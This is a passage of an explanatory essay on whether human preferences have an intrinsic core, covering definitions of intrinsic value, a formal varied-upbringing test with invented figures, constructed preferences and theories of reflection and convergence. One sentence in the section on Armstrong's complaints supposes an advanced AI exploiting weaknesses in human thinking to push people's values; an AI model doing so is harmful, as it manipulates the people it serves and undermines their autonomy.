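# Do human preferences have an intrinsic core? Genes, culture and the definition of "intrinsic"

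## What does "intrinsic preference" mean?

An intrinsic preference is, roughly, one that belongs to a person and not to their circumstances. People's genes and where and how they grew up both shape what they want, and the phrase suggests that some of those wants are more truly their own than others. Philosophers, economists and psychologists use it, or similar terms, in at least four senses: a want that serves no further want, a want present from birth, a want that would survive a different childhood, or a want that its owner would stand by after thinking it over. Whether people have a core, meaning a set of intrinsic preferences, depends on which sense the writer intends.

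Suppose a woman grows up in a household that puts duty to parents above almost everything else. At thirty she turns down a job in a distant city to look after her father, and she does not regret it. If she had instead been adopted at birth by a family in a place where people admire those who strike out on their own, she would have taken the job and not regretted that either. One could say that both preferences are hers, since she would hold each sincerely, or that neither is, since each depends on where she happened to be raised. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that people embrace some of the influences that formed them as part of a "core" and reject others as errors, and that it is unclear how they can choose where to draw the line. The usual approach, he writes, is to absorb the values of one's culture without thinking much about the line.

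### Preference, value and desire

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one option or state of the world over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard form as "Agent A prefers X to Y", so a preference always belongs to an agent and compares two things.

A desire is a state of mind directed at one thing, and it doesn't require comparing that thing with anything else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), someone who desires tea tends to make some, finds the thought of tea pleasant and keeps returning to it. According to the most widely held theory, the essential part of desire is the disposition to act; according to rival theories, it is pleasure, the appearance of goodness, or attention. A person can also desire one thing but prefer another. A man who gets up and makes breakfast while longing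 for his bed desires to stay in it but prefers to get up.

A value is a broad, lasting goal that guides many particular preferences. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Shalom Schwartz (2023) sorts the values that people recognise across cultures into ten types. For example, honouring parents falls under conformity, and choosing one's own goals falls under self-direction. People rank these values by importance, and most actions serve some values but work against others. Going to church may express tradition and conformity but work against hedonism and stimulation. Values differ from norms and attitudes because they reach beyond any specific action or situation (Schwartz 2022, 2023). Most psychologists use the word in about this way, according to *Psychology and Value*.

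The three can differ in practice, so a survey that measures one can mislead about another. Schwartz gives the example of people who choose "protecting freedom of speech" as their country's most important goal. Most presumably value openness and tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government might make the same choice. Preferences can also change while the value behind them stays the same. A well-known four-item questionnaire sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and post-materialists, who put freedom and self-expression first. When researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. A reader who mistook these answers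 for values would conclude that people's deepest goals change with economic conditions.

Theorists make the same mistake with one another. In the discussion under *The heritability of human values*, a critique from behaviour genetics, a commenter considers Pope and Turner's claim that human values are habits of response that grow out of crude inborn reward circuits, not "genetically hard-coded" drives. The commenter objects that they write "values" where he would write "desires". He likes a certain brand of chocolate, a certain river, a certain neighbour and thousands of other things, and there obviously isn't a gene for each. A geneticist who finds that genes influence how much people care about tradition has not contradicted this, because the finding is about a value rather than a desire like his liking for the river.

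### Four senses of "intrinsic"

The oldest philosophical sense of "intrinsic" distinguishes ends from means. In *Intrinsic Values*, the entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg (2018) defines an intrinsic value as something people value for itself, not merely for its consequences, and would still value if it caused nothing else. His test is to imagine the thing without its effects. Money fails because most people would see it as only paper if hyperinflation meant it could buy nothing. A pleasurable experience passes because it would be odd to ask what someone got out of it besides the pleasure.

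The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed an earlier version of this test in 1903, asking which things would be good if they existed "in absolute isolation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reaches the same idea by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually there is no further reason to give, and whatever is left "just is" good. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected that this conflates the value a thing has as an end, which she calls final value, with the value it has through its own internal properties, for which she reserves the word "intrinsic". A beautifully enamelled frying pan might be good as an end partly because of its role in people's lives, which is not an internal property of the pan. In her terms,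 Greenberg's intrinsic values are final values. Neither term specifies where the want came from.

The test is also hard to apply. Greenberg imagines someone who asks whether he values a pile of gold coins for itself, remembers to rule out spending them, but forgets to rule out melting them into a statue of himself. Many wants are also both intrinsic and instrumental. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep. When Greenberg surveyed Americans on 60 candidate values, 74% reported their own happiness as an intrinsic value, 63% that others love them, and 60% that humans are kind to each other. He warned his audience to treat these results very cautiously.

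"Intrinsic" can instead mean innate, rather than wanted for its own sake. The two senses would apply to the same desire if psychological hedonism were true, since it holds that people desire only pleasure for its own sake and are born desiring it. But anyone who thinks people want many things for their own sake has to separate the two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some of these desires may be innate, such as those for pleasure, gentle touch, and adequate food and drink. But a fan's desire for the Columbus Blue Jackets to win is not innate, even if he wants it for its own sake.

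In a third use, a preference is intrinsic if it stays the same whatever the upbringing. Under the proposed varied-upbringing test, which makes this sense precise, a preference is intrinsic if the same person would hold it after many different upbringings. Such stability and innateness can each occur without the other. Schwartz derives his ten values from the biological needs of individuals, the requirements of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare needs of groups. Conformity comes from the social requirements, because people who live together must restrain impulses that would hurt others. If every workable society has to teach some restraint, a person would come to value it in any of them without being born valuing it. Conversely, someone with an inborn appetite for excitement might become a missionary in one town and a gambler in another. Schwartz describes value priorities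 as adaptations of needs and temperaments to a particular social environment.

In the last sense, an intrinsic preference is one that a person endorses on reflection, meaning one they would hold after fuller information, clear thinking and consideration of their own motives. People have preferences about their preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking. Even a want that someone pursues for its own sake can fail this standard, and a person can endorse an ideal without yet wanting what it recommends. Greenberg insists that what people believe they should value is not all that they do value, and that deciding one value is the true one does not stop them from holding the others. After reading philosophy, he had concluded that, beyond himself and the people close to him, he cared only about happiness and suffering,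 but he later thought he had misdescribed his own mind.

Two examples show how much the senses differ. A taste for sugar is innate, but people who have diabetes or are trying to lose weight may wish they didn't have it. A believer learns devotion to a particular faith from parents or a congregation, but may hold to it for its own sake and after long reflection. The table compares these examples with some of the earlier cases. Its entries describe the typical person, and exceptions are easy to find.

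| Want | For its own sake | Innate | Stable across upbringings | Endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The taste of sugar | Yes | Yes | Largely | Often not |
| Devotion to a particular faith | Often | No | No | Often |
| Money | No | No | Wherever people use money | Usually, as a means |
| Victory for the home team | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| A cigarette, for a smoker who wants to stop | Partly | No | No | No |

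The columns give different answers for the woman who stayed with her father. If she would care for him with nobody watching and nothing to gain, she wants to do it for its own sake, whatever she would have wanted in the life she did not lead. She was not born with either ranking. Neither ranking is stable, so a stable preference would have to be something her two lives have in common, perhaps a wish to deserve the respect of the people around her. Reflection might leave each version of her content with the ranking she already has.

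### A personal core and a shared core

A core may belong to one person or to everyone. A personal core is the set of preferences intrinsic to one individual, and it could differ from a neighbour's in every item. A shared core is a set that nearly all humans have. (Writers on welfare also speak of "core" preferences, meaning those that matter most to a person's well-being, which is a separate idea.)

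Evidence for a shared core is often offered as evidence for a personal one, and vice versa. Schwartz reports that studies in more than 65 countries support the distinctness of his value types. This suggests that people in many places sort their goals along similar lines, which supports a shared core. It does not show that any individual would keep the same priorities after a different childhood. Both versions of the woman would recognise family duty and independence as values, but they would rank them differently. Findings that inherited differences help explain why one neighbour is more traditional than another support personal cores. If anything, they count against the idea that everybody's core is the same.

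A shared core might also consist of limits on people's priorities rather than a ranking of them. Schwartz holds that needs and inborn temperament restrict which priorities a society can successfully pass on. On this view, parents and teachers have to tolerate some pleasure-seeking and thrill-seeking, even where it disrupts social life. This modest core would allow large differences between cultures and between people.

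### Armstrong's four complaints

Stuart Armstrong's *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018) describes human values as contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable. Armstrong uses "values", "preferences" and "morals" interchangeably because all of them express that one state of the world or course of action is better than another. But a defect in someone's preferences need not be a defect in their values, so his complaints need to be sorted by which of these they apply to.

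Values are contradictory when people hold firm opinions that conflict. Armstrong's examples include enjoying food while wanting to be thin, and being loyal to family while holding more universal values. A commenter replied that the first example is just a balance between two parts of a single goal. That works when the person has settled how much of one part to trade for the other, but many people have not. An intrinsic core would not remove the conflict, because both the appetite and the wish to be healthy could be intrinsic in any of the four senses, and so could loyalty to kin and concern for strangers.

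Preferences are underdefined when people have no strong opinion and the wording of a question determines their answer. Armstrong's earlier post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a survey of Americans in 1950. When asked first whether "communist" journalists could report freely from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists could report freely from the USSR. With the order reversed, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones. Presumably those who had just claimed access for their own side felt bound to grant it to the other.

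Whether a core would help here depends on the kind of gap in a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incomplete preferences: those that more knowledge or reflection would complete in exactly one way, those that could be completed in several ways, and those that nothing can complete. The commenter was optimistic that a person who could live for a while in each of two possible worlds would choose between them with much more confidence. If so, there was already an answer to find. But the survey suggests that respondents may have valued both fairness and security all along without ever deciding how the two applied to foreign reporters. A core made of broad values would not settle that question.

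Armstrong's third complaint is that people's values shift with social pressure, new information and changes in life-role, often without the person noticing. A core answers this complaint most directly, provided that it is stable and that the changes happen in the preferences that depend on it. Some changes clearly do happen there. For example, someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may stop preferring fluoride toothpaste but still want healthy teeth. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences meeting new prices and incomes could explain even addiction and fashion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this method can cover every case. When the commenter suggested something similar, Armstrong replied that people change the values themselves, through experience and under pressure from others.

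Manipulation is a special case of change in which a capable person, or potentially an advanced AI, exploits weaknesses in human thinking to push values in a chosen direction. The talk *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* accepts that values are malleable and asks which changes are legitimate. If people have a core of reflective preferences, a change could be judged by whether the person would endorse it after learning how it came about. Armstrong saw a difficulty with any such standard. He answered the question of whether drunken behaviour reveals people's true values with "do you want it to?", and noted that people will probably make that decision sober. An innate core would give even less protection, because a confectioner who wants to change what people eat can start from their inborn taste for sugar.

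## Can varied upbringing reveal intrinsic preferences?

The varied-upbringing test is easy to apply to one childhood and one alternative, as with the woman who stayed with her father but would have left if another family had adopted her. Applying it more widely requires deciding which upbringings to compare, how similar the resulting preferences must be, and how to describe them. Each decision can change whether a preference counts as intrinsic, even if the person stays the same.

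The varied-upbringing test has no standard published form for preferences, so any formal version is a reconstruction. It most closely resembles accounts of innateness. Mallon and Weinberg (2006) discuss philosophers, including Stephen Stich, André Ariew and Elliott Sober, who identify innateness with developmental invariance. In the most basic version of this view, a trait is innate to the extent that it develops across a wide range of environments. The test applies the same criterion to preferences.

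### A formal statement

Let g be a person's genotype, meaning their complete set of genes, and let e be an upbringing, meaning everything else that acts on them before adulthood. P(g, e) is the preference that they have as an adult. The test holds g fixed and lets e range over a set of upbringings, E. The preference is intrinsic if there is a single point c for which

d(P(g, e), c) ≤ δ for every e in E.

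Here d is the distance between two preferences, and δ is the largest distance at which they still count as the same. If δ is zero, every upbringing must lead to exactly the same preference. Someone who thinks a few very unusual childhoods shouldn't matter can require this for most of E, say 95%, instead of all of it.

Fixing the genotype g and letting the environment vary gives a function, P(g, ·), that biologists call a reaction norm. A gardener can plot a plant's reaction norm for height by growing cuttings from it at several altitudes. The cuttings all have the same genes, so the curve shows how that genotype responds to altitude, and a flat curve means that altitude doesn't affect height. A preference is intrinsic if its reaction norm is flat, or nearly flat, over E.

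Nobody can plot this curve for a human preference, because each person grows up only once and so provides a single point on it. Researchers can get closer with animals. Ariew (1996) describes experiments in which mallards raised in isolation, with no chance to learn courtship from other ducks, still tend to court. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz concluded that such behaviour is innate, because he counted any unlearned behaviour as innate.

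Ariew proposed defining innateness as canalization rather than as a flat reaction norm. Canalization means that development is buffered against disturbance, so it reaches the same outcome despite it. A flat reaction norm shows only that outcomes match, and they can match for other reasons. If every upbringing in E includes a hot stove, every adult will prefer not to touch one, and most of them will have learned this by being burned. Mallon and Weinberg consider a similar objection to invariance accounts, that they count some learned traits as innate. The objection is weaker against the varied-upbringing test, which measures only whether a preference is stable.

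The formula simplifies in two ways. It assumes that genotype and upbringing fully determine a preference, but chance events in development presumably matter too. With chance included, P(g, e) would be a distribution of possible preferences, and a preference could fail the test even if upbringing had no effect on it. The formula also treats "the same person" as "the same genotype", although identical twins share a genotype and are two people. The test is also different from measuring heritability, which concerns differences between members of a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* warns against confusing heritability with innateness, and the same warning applies here.

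### Two people and four upbringings

Suppose the preference is the weight someone gives to autonomy when it conflicts with their family's wishes, from 0 (autonomy never counts) to 1 (nothing else counts). The table gives invented weights for two people, A and B, after each of four upbringings.

| Upbringing | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A farming village where elders arrange work and marriage | 0.62 | 0.20 |
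| A devout household in a small town | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| A city household that expects children to choose for themselves | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A progressive boarding school far from home | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Largest distance from the mean | 0.03 | 0.30 |

With δ set at 0.05, A passes. All four of her results lie within 0.03 of 0.61, so we can reasonably say that she cares about autonomy to roughly that degree and that her childhood changed the figure only slightly.

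B fails for every value of c. Even the best choice, 0.50, is 0.30 away from two of his results. The mean is also a bad guide to what B "really" wants. A counsellor who told him to weigh autonomy and family equally because that is his average would be recommending a balance that none of the four versions of him holds. The closest is 0.25 away.

Still, B is consistent in one respect. In all four places, he takes on the outlook of the people around him much more fully than A does.

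### Which upbringings count

B passes easily if E contains only the village and the devout household, because both results lie within 0.025 of 0.225. An investigator who had seen only upbringings like these would conclude that B is dutiful by nature, while one who had seen only the city household and the boarding school would conclude the opposite with equal confidence.

Adding an upbringing to E can make A fail. Suppose E also includes a childhood of hunger and neglect, after which she gives autonomy a weight of only 0.10 because she would trade almost anything for security. The best single point is then 0.37, and her two most extreme results are each 0.27 away from it.

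Most people would want to exclude that childhood, along with any that amounts to indoctrination. Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, thinks this is partly feasible because the harshest ways of changing what people value leave visible damage. His examples include teaching people that they must not think rationally about certain topics, terrifying them with threats of eternal torture, and instilling crippling guilt. One can rule these out, though some cases are unclear. But he adds that nurture still has very significant effects among the remaining upbringings. Nothing in the table has to involve abuse, yet B's results differ by as much as 0.60.

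Excluding indoctrination also risks circular reasoning. A parent who insists on weekly worship and a parent who forbids it may each accuse the other of indoctrinating a child, and it is hard to judge between them without a view about what the child should end up believing. If an investigator excludes upbringings because of the preferences they produce, the remaining upbringings will lead to similar preferences only because the investigator has removed the exceptions.

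Another approach is to look for a natural upbringing. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman, a critic of Lorenz, held that natural selection favours genomes that lead to adaptive characteristics "in a normal developmental environment", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. For many songbirds that environment includes adults of their own species, and chicks that grow up without them do not develop the usual song. The sensible conclusion is that the song is still typical of the species, and that these chicks are silent or sing the wrong song because something normal was missing from their upbringing.

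Dearnaley asks what the equivalent would be for humans: what "true" way of bringing up children would produce "true human nature"? The closest he can find to a unique answer is the habitat in which humans evolved, probably a hunter-gatherer tribe on the African savanna with palaeolithic technology. He sees two problems with this answer. Hunter-gatherer cultures vary a lot, so the habitat doesn't determine a single upbringing. B might learn deference in one band and independence in another. Growing up there would also produce adults with little education beyond hunting, gathering and simple crafts, and no developed views on most of what people now have preferences about.

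Even if all hunter-gatherers had raised their children in the same way, the preference B would have formed among them would not necessarily be more his own than the one he formed in a city. Selection in that setting may explain why his genotype responds to upbringing as it does, but giving the ancestral childhood this authority would require a separate argument. The songbird example does not provide one, because nobody thinks that a person who grew up in a city has failed to develop properly.

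Sampling from the upbringings that people actually have would avoid judgments about normality, but whether a person's preference counted as intrinsic would then depend on what happens in other people's homes. If nine in ten of the world's upbringings resembled the village and the devout household, B would pass a version of the test that allows exceptions in one case out of ten, with a core of about 0.2. If families in distant countries then became more permissive, until permissive upbringings were as common as the other kind, he would fail. This does not fit the idea that an intrinsic preference belongs to the person and not to their circumstances.

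Whether a preference counts as intrinsic therefore always depends on E, so anyone who claims that someone's preference is intrinsic should describe the upbringings in which that preference would persist. A's result means more than B's in the first two homes because it holds across a wider range of upbringings.

### How far apart two preferences are

Whether the 0.06 range in A's results is small depends on how much other people vary. If nearly everyone alive gave autonomy a weight between 0.58 and 0.64, A's weight could fall at either end of the human range depending on which of the four childhoods she had. If A has a personal core, her results should vary little across upbringings compared with the differences between people. Otherwise, we learn little about her in particular from the part that stays stable.

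Measuring choices can also give a different answer from measuring weights. Suppose a firm in another city makes A an offer that she would accept only if her weight on autonomy were above 0.61. She accepts it after the village and boarding-school upbringings but refuses it after the other two, although her weight is nearly the same after all four. B, meanwhile, is offered a post so remote that only someone with a weight above 0.9 would take it, and he refuses it after all four upbringings.

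The problem grows when several values are involved. One person's weights might be 0.34 for autonomy, 0.33 for security and 0.33 for tradition after one upbringing, and 0.32, 0.34 and 0.34 after another. The weights have hardly changed, but autonomy has dropped from first place to last. A second person's weights might go from 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which is a large change that leaves the order the same. A researcher who compares weights would call the first person stable and the second unstable, and one who compares rankings would conclude the opposite.

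Which of the two measures is right depends on the purpose. Rankings are enough to predict what someone will do when two values conflict directly and the stakes are equal. But most decisions involve a lot of one value against a little of another, and predicting those requires weights. Researchers should choose d based on what they want to know about the person, and they should do so before seeing the results.

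### Wanting respect and wanting to be a priest

Suppose a man wants to be a priest, but would have wanted to be a ship's captain if he had grown up in a port, a union leader if he had grown up in a mining town, and a professor if he had grown up in a family of academics. His preference fails the test because he has a different ambition in each life. But in all four lives he wants a position in which people look up to him, so the same preference passes if it is described as a wish for respect.

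In consumer research, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) argue in *The Synthesis of Preference* that the stable part of a preference is a disposition towards "meta-attributes" such as pleasure, comfort and speed, and that preferences for particular products arise from it. A buyer may consistently want a fast computer, but decide only when choosing one whether that means a quicker processor or more cores. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already be disposed towards sweet food, and so prefer chocolate to broccoli the first time she tastes both.

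It is hard to know how coarse the description of a preference should be. "Wants respect" can become "wants a good life", and then "wants something". Formally, a coarser description is a function D that puts different preferences into the same category, and the test then applies to D(P(g, e)). Every preference is intrinsic if D has only one category, and almost none are if D is so fine that it separates a priest in one parish from a priest in the next.

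It helps to decide how general the description will be before looking at the results, and to require that it rule something out. "Wants respect" meets the second requirement fairly well. It implies that the man would turn down well-paid work that his neighbours despised, while someone who wanted only comfort would take it. But it doesn't predict whether he would enter a seminary or go to sea.

Abstract descriptions also tend to turn a personal core into a shared one. Most people want respect, so finding this wish in all four of the man's lives does little to distinguish him from anyone else. He may differ from others in how strongly he wants respect compared with comfort or safety. If that strength varied between people but stayed the same across one person's upbringings, it would belong to a personal core. But it would then be a weight like the one in the table, and the questions about distance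 would apply again.

### The whole function as the core

Philosophers of biology have had similar trouble with innateness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews invariance, canalization and other proposals, reports shortcomings in each, and considers whether to drop the distinction between innate and acquired. For preferences, a less drastic option is to define the core as the whole reaction norm, P(g, ·), instead of a single point. B's core would then be the pattern in his column of the table, about 0.2 in one kind of home and about 0.8 in the other.

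A contributor to an online discussion of evolved moral intuitions gave an example of what an intrinsic core might contain. Suppose the balance people strike between individual freedom and social cohesion depends fairly consistently on how much danger their society seemed to be in as they grew up. The contributor suggested that this tendency might be an evolutionary adaptation. If so, the definition of human values should include a conditional, roughly "if society was in danger during your formative years, give more weight to cohesion".

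An advantage of this reply is that we don't have to declare one upbringing the true one. We can also distinguish between people who currently want the same thing. After the boarding school, B gives autonomy a weight of 0.75, and someone else might give it that weight after any childhood. The two would make the same choices today, but in an obvious sense they differ by nature, and the function captures this difference.

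The main drawback of defining the core as a reaction norm is that the claim that people have an intrinsic core could no longer be false. Every genotype has a reaction norm, even one that would lead to an unrelated preference in every home. Under the original test, it was at least possible that A had a core for autonomy and B did not.

The function also doesn't determine what B wants. If a friend asks whether B would be happier taking a job far from his parents, the function gives one answer for each upbringing. To get a single answer, the friend has to choose a particular upbringing e. Choosing B's actual upbringing returns the preference he has now, including any effects of indoctrination. Choosing any other upbringing raises the question of why that one should count, which the reply was meant to avoid.

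The function is also hard to learn about. An investigator can observe only one of its values, from B's life, and has to infer the rest from other people, whose genes differ from B's. The list of possible upbringings keeps growing. Nobody in 1900 could have grown up with the internet, so nobody then could have observed how any genotype responds to it.

A middle course is to keep only the limits of the function. A's weight on autonomy stays between 0.58 and 0.64, and B's between 0.20 and 0.80. B's range is wide, but it excludes indifference to autonomy or to his family, which none of the four upbringings produces. This resembles the modest core of limits that Schwartz's account suggests. A claim about these limits can be false, and it gives some guidance. But the limits still depend on E, because adding an upbringing can widen the range but never narrow it.

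### Inherent and constructed preferences

Upbringing affects preferences over years, but psychologists and marketing researchers have paid more attention to influences that act within minutes, such as the wording of a question or the other products on a shelf. Many of them have concluded that people often construct a preference while choosing, rather than simply recalling one they already had.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing professor, did some of this work. In one experiment he ran with the psychologist Amos Tversky, participants split evenly between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240. When other participants could also choose a top model at about $470, 57% took the middle camera and only 22% took the cheapest. The top model made the $240 camera look like a compromise, though it gave nobody a reason to change their mind about the two cheaper cameras. By the mid-1990s, according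 to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010), Simonson had concluded that buyers often have no preferences.

He later came to think researchers might have exaggerated how irrational consumers are, and argued that people also have inherent preferences. Kivetz and colleagues quote his definition of these as stable components or dispositions that a person has for a long time, "even before being tested". His example was a pillow he liked at once, apparently because it met a preference he hadn't known he had. In his view, people can even be receptive to things that don't exist yet, and inherent preferences have the most influence when someone actually experiences an object. People construct their preferences more when they compare options on paper, because they find it hard to judge how good a feature is on its own and easy to judge which of two options has more of it.

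In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (2008), Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues had participants choose between job offers and measured how much they wanted various features of a job before the choice, around the time of it, and later. Participants' preferences shifted to support the job they were choosing, then moved back towards where they had started. This return suggests that participants brought something fairly stable to the choice.

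Simonson's critics did not dispute that some preferences are stable. *Preference construction and preference stability: Putting the pillow to rest* (2008) argues that construction and stability are compatible and that his notion of an inherent preference is unclear. Someone who constructs a preference in the same way every time will keep arriving at the same one. The paper also notes that construction can affect how much people enjoy an experience, as well as their predictions about it, so enjoying the pillow at home would not prove that the preference existed beforehand. Kivetz and colleagues are more sympathetic to Simonson, but they concede that it is currently difficult to test whether a particular choice came from an inherent preference or from one constructed at the time, perhaps because something about the shop made the pillow appealing.

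They also describe a model by Tversky and Simonson that includes both kinds of preference. With the symbols slightly changed, it is

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · c(x, S).

V is how attractive option x is in the set of options S. Its value to the person whatever else is available is v(x), c(x, S) is what the other options add or take away, and θ is the weight of that context. If θ is zero, adding the $470 camera cannot change anyone's ranking of the other two. Kivetz and colleagues mention another possibility, in which the context distorts the underlying values rather than being added to them.

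An inherent preference in this sense need not be intrinsic under the varied-upbringing test. Kivetz and colleagues list early childhood experience alongside genes among the sources of people's dispositions, so a different childhood could change v(x) itself. Carlson and Bond (2006) proposed reducing the influence of context by having people react to features such as leather, nylon or rubber before seeing any products. A shopper who has already thought "I don't like leather" should be harder to sway with an irrelevant comparison. This brings the measurement closer to v(x), but it cannot reveal whether the shopper would have liked leather after growing up on a cattle ranch. Even if B gave autonomy a weight of 0.75 every time he was asked after the boarding school, we would not know what weight he would have given it after growing up in the village.

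The test does, however, depend on preferences being stable across situations. If B's weight on autonomy moved between 0.2 and 0.8 depending on how someone phrased the question, P(g, e) would have no definite value to compare for any upbringing.

The level of description also matters. *On the Heritability of Consumer Decision Making* (Simonson and Sela, 2011), a twin study, found a large heritable effect on the preference for compromise options. A buyer's preference for the $240 camera may depend on whether the $470 one is also offered, while the tendency to choose the middle of any range is a lasting and partly genetic trait. A heritability figure cannot show whether that tendency would survive a different upbringing.

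## Would reflection lead people to the same preferences?

Most adults can reconsider what they want, even though nobody can repeat a childhood. Some philosophers therefore look for a person's real preferences in what she would want after reflection, rather than in what different upbringings would have in common. The woman who stayed with her father and the woman she would have become in her adoptive family disagree about how much duty to parents should count. Suppose both learned all the relevant facts, heard every argument and thought clearly. If they then agreed, reflection could uncover a core of preferences that both women share. If they still disagreed, each would only have a more carefully considered version of what she learned at home.

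### What reflection involves

The least demanding account looks only at attitudes a person already has, and doesn't require her to learn anything new. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He thought that if an addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, he identifies with that desire even if he takes the drug. But someone whose parents taught her to be ashamed of ambition could sincerely want to be less ambitious, and that second-order desire would come from her upbringing as much as the ambition did.

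John Rawls described a more demanding kind of reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with the judgments they are most confident of and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing, and they continue until their principles and judgments fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In its wider form, the person also considers rival moral views and the arguments for them.

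Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) tests desires against facts instead of principles. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant information to mind. A man who avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four might lose the aversion after enough vivid reminders that most dogs are harmless. But Brandt accepted that childhood conditioning might make some desires so firm that no amount of information would remove them, and that his definition would not count these desires as irrational.

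In the 1980s, Peter Railton and David Lewis described idealised valuers. Railton imagined a fully informed version of a person and asked what this adviser would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. The informed version of him would want him to want clear fluids. Railton asked what the adviser would want for the traveller because the adviser isn't thirsty and doesn't need the fluids himself. Lewis defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that the ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

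Eliezer Yudkowsky combined several of these ideas in coherent extrapolated volition, which he proposed in 2004 as an initial goal for a very powerful AI system. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains the idea for a single person as what they would want if they knew more facts, considered more arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. A friend who asks for orange juice would presumably accept lemonade if he knew there was no juice in the refrigerator. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop if she could see how much bitterness towards the people who wear them lay behind her campaign. Arbital lists reflective equilibrium and Railton's adviser among the theory's closest antecedents.

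For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky added that people should be imagined as if they "had grown up farther together". Unlike knowing more or thinking faster, this condition changes people's shared history. If two strangers would agree after growing up together, their agreement might come from the shared upbringing, just as siblings often share their parents' religion, so it wouldn't show that they already had the same underlying preferences.

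Few of these writers claimed that everyone would reach the same conclusions. Rawls declined to assume that one person's equilibrium would match another's, and Lewis left open whether all people are disposed to value the same things. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on people's extrapolated wishes where they converge, which allows that many may not. Michael Smith went further in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that talk of what people have reason to do presupposes that fully rational people would converge in what they want.

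### The convergence claim

"Convergence" can mean that one person would reach the same end by different routes, or that different people would reach the same end. To state the first claim exactly, let x be a person's current view and let a be a consideration, meaning a fact, an argument or an experience. A rule of reflection, R, gives the view that they hold after taking a into account, R(x, a). The order of two considerations, a and b, makes no difference if

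R(R(x, a), b) = R(R(x, b), a).

If this holds for every view and every pair of considerations, then any finite list of considerations leads to the same final view in any order, because repeatedly swapping neighbours can turn any order into any other.

A commenter made this claim in a 2010 forum discussion under the post *Against Cryonics & For Cost-Effective Charity*. Another participant had pointed out that different cultures often have contradictory mores and act on them, and doubted that evolution shapes human values strongly enough to outweigh this. The commenter answered that people have conflicting psychological drives and have to resolve the conflicts to arrive at definite values. The commenter tentatively assumed that this process is "confluent", a computer science term for systems in which different sequences of steps can lead to the same result. For example, we can simplify (1 +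 2) × (3 + 4) by working out either bracket first. On this view, a culture is a collection of moral arguments that biases people towards some conclusions, and the biases would cancel out if moral argument is confluent.

Suppose the woman's own parents taught her a, her adoptive parents would have taught her b, and she would have started from the same x in either home. If she later hears b in the first life and a in the second, she has heard both arguments in each life, only in a different order. By the equation, she reaches the same view in both lives, so the difference in upbringing cancels out.

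But this requires each version of her to eventually encounter everything the other learned, and hearing an argument every Sunday for eighteen years to count for no more than hearing it once. Her upbringing must also have affected her only through what she learned and the arguments she heard, yet a childhood of hunger can change someone's priorities without giving her any argument for the change. Even if all these conditions held, the result would be a personal core, since two people with different genes might start from a different x or reflect by a different R.

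### A case in which order matters

As before, a person gives autonomy a weight from 0 to 1 when it conflicts with her family's wishes. She starts at 0.5. She accepts an argument for a new weight only if that weight is within 0.3 of her current one, and if she accepts it, she moves halfway towards the new weight.

Suppose she first hears an argument for 0.8. It is just close enough to her view, so she moves to 0.65. She then hears an argument for 0.2, rejects it because it is 0.45 away from her new view, and stays at 0.65. If she hears the argument for 0.2 first, she moves to 0.35, rejects the argument for 0.8 as too far away, and stays at 0.35. In both cases she hears the same two arguments and applies the same rule.

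Longer reflection widens the gap. If she goes over both arguments again, the version at 0.65 again accepts the argument for 0.8 and moves to 0.725, while the version at 0.35 moves to 0.275. With enough repetition they approach 0.8 and 0.2, so the gap grows from 0.30 towards 0.60. Each would also feel surer of her view, since the only argument against it now seems far-fetched.

A commenter in the 2010 discussion objected to confluence on similar grounds, writing that moral arguments change both people's estimates of what is valuable and the criteria by which they judge later arguments. The commenter who had proposed confluence conceded that unmodified humans don't reason in the way it requires, and called the idea mostly speculation. The claim then applied only to an idealised process that nobody had yet described.

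### Rules under which order makes no difference

The problem also occurs without the threshold. If the woman accepts every argument and moves halfway toward each one, the last argument has the most influence, so she ends at 0.425 or 0.575 depending on their order. The table compares these rules with two others.

| Rule | 0.8, then 0.2 | 0.2, then 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept arguments within 0.3 of the current view and move halfway | 0.65 | 0.35 |
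| Accept every argument and move halfway | 0.425 | 0.575 |
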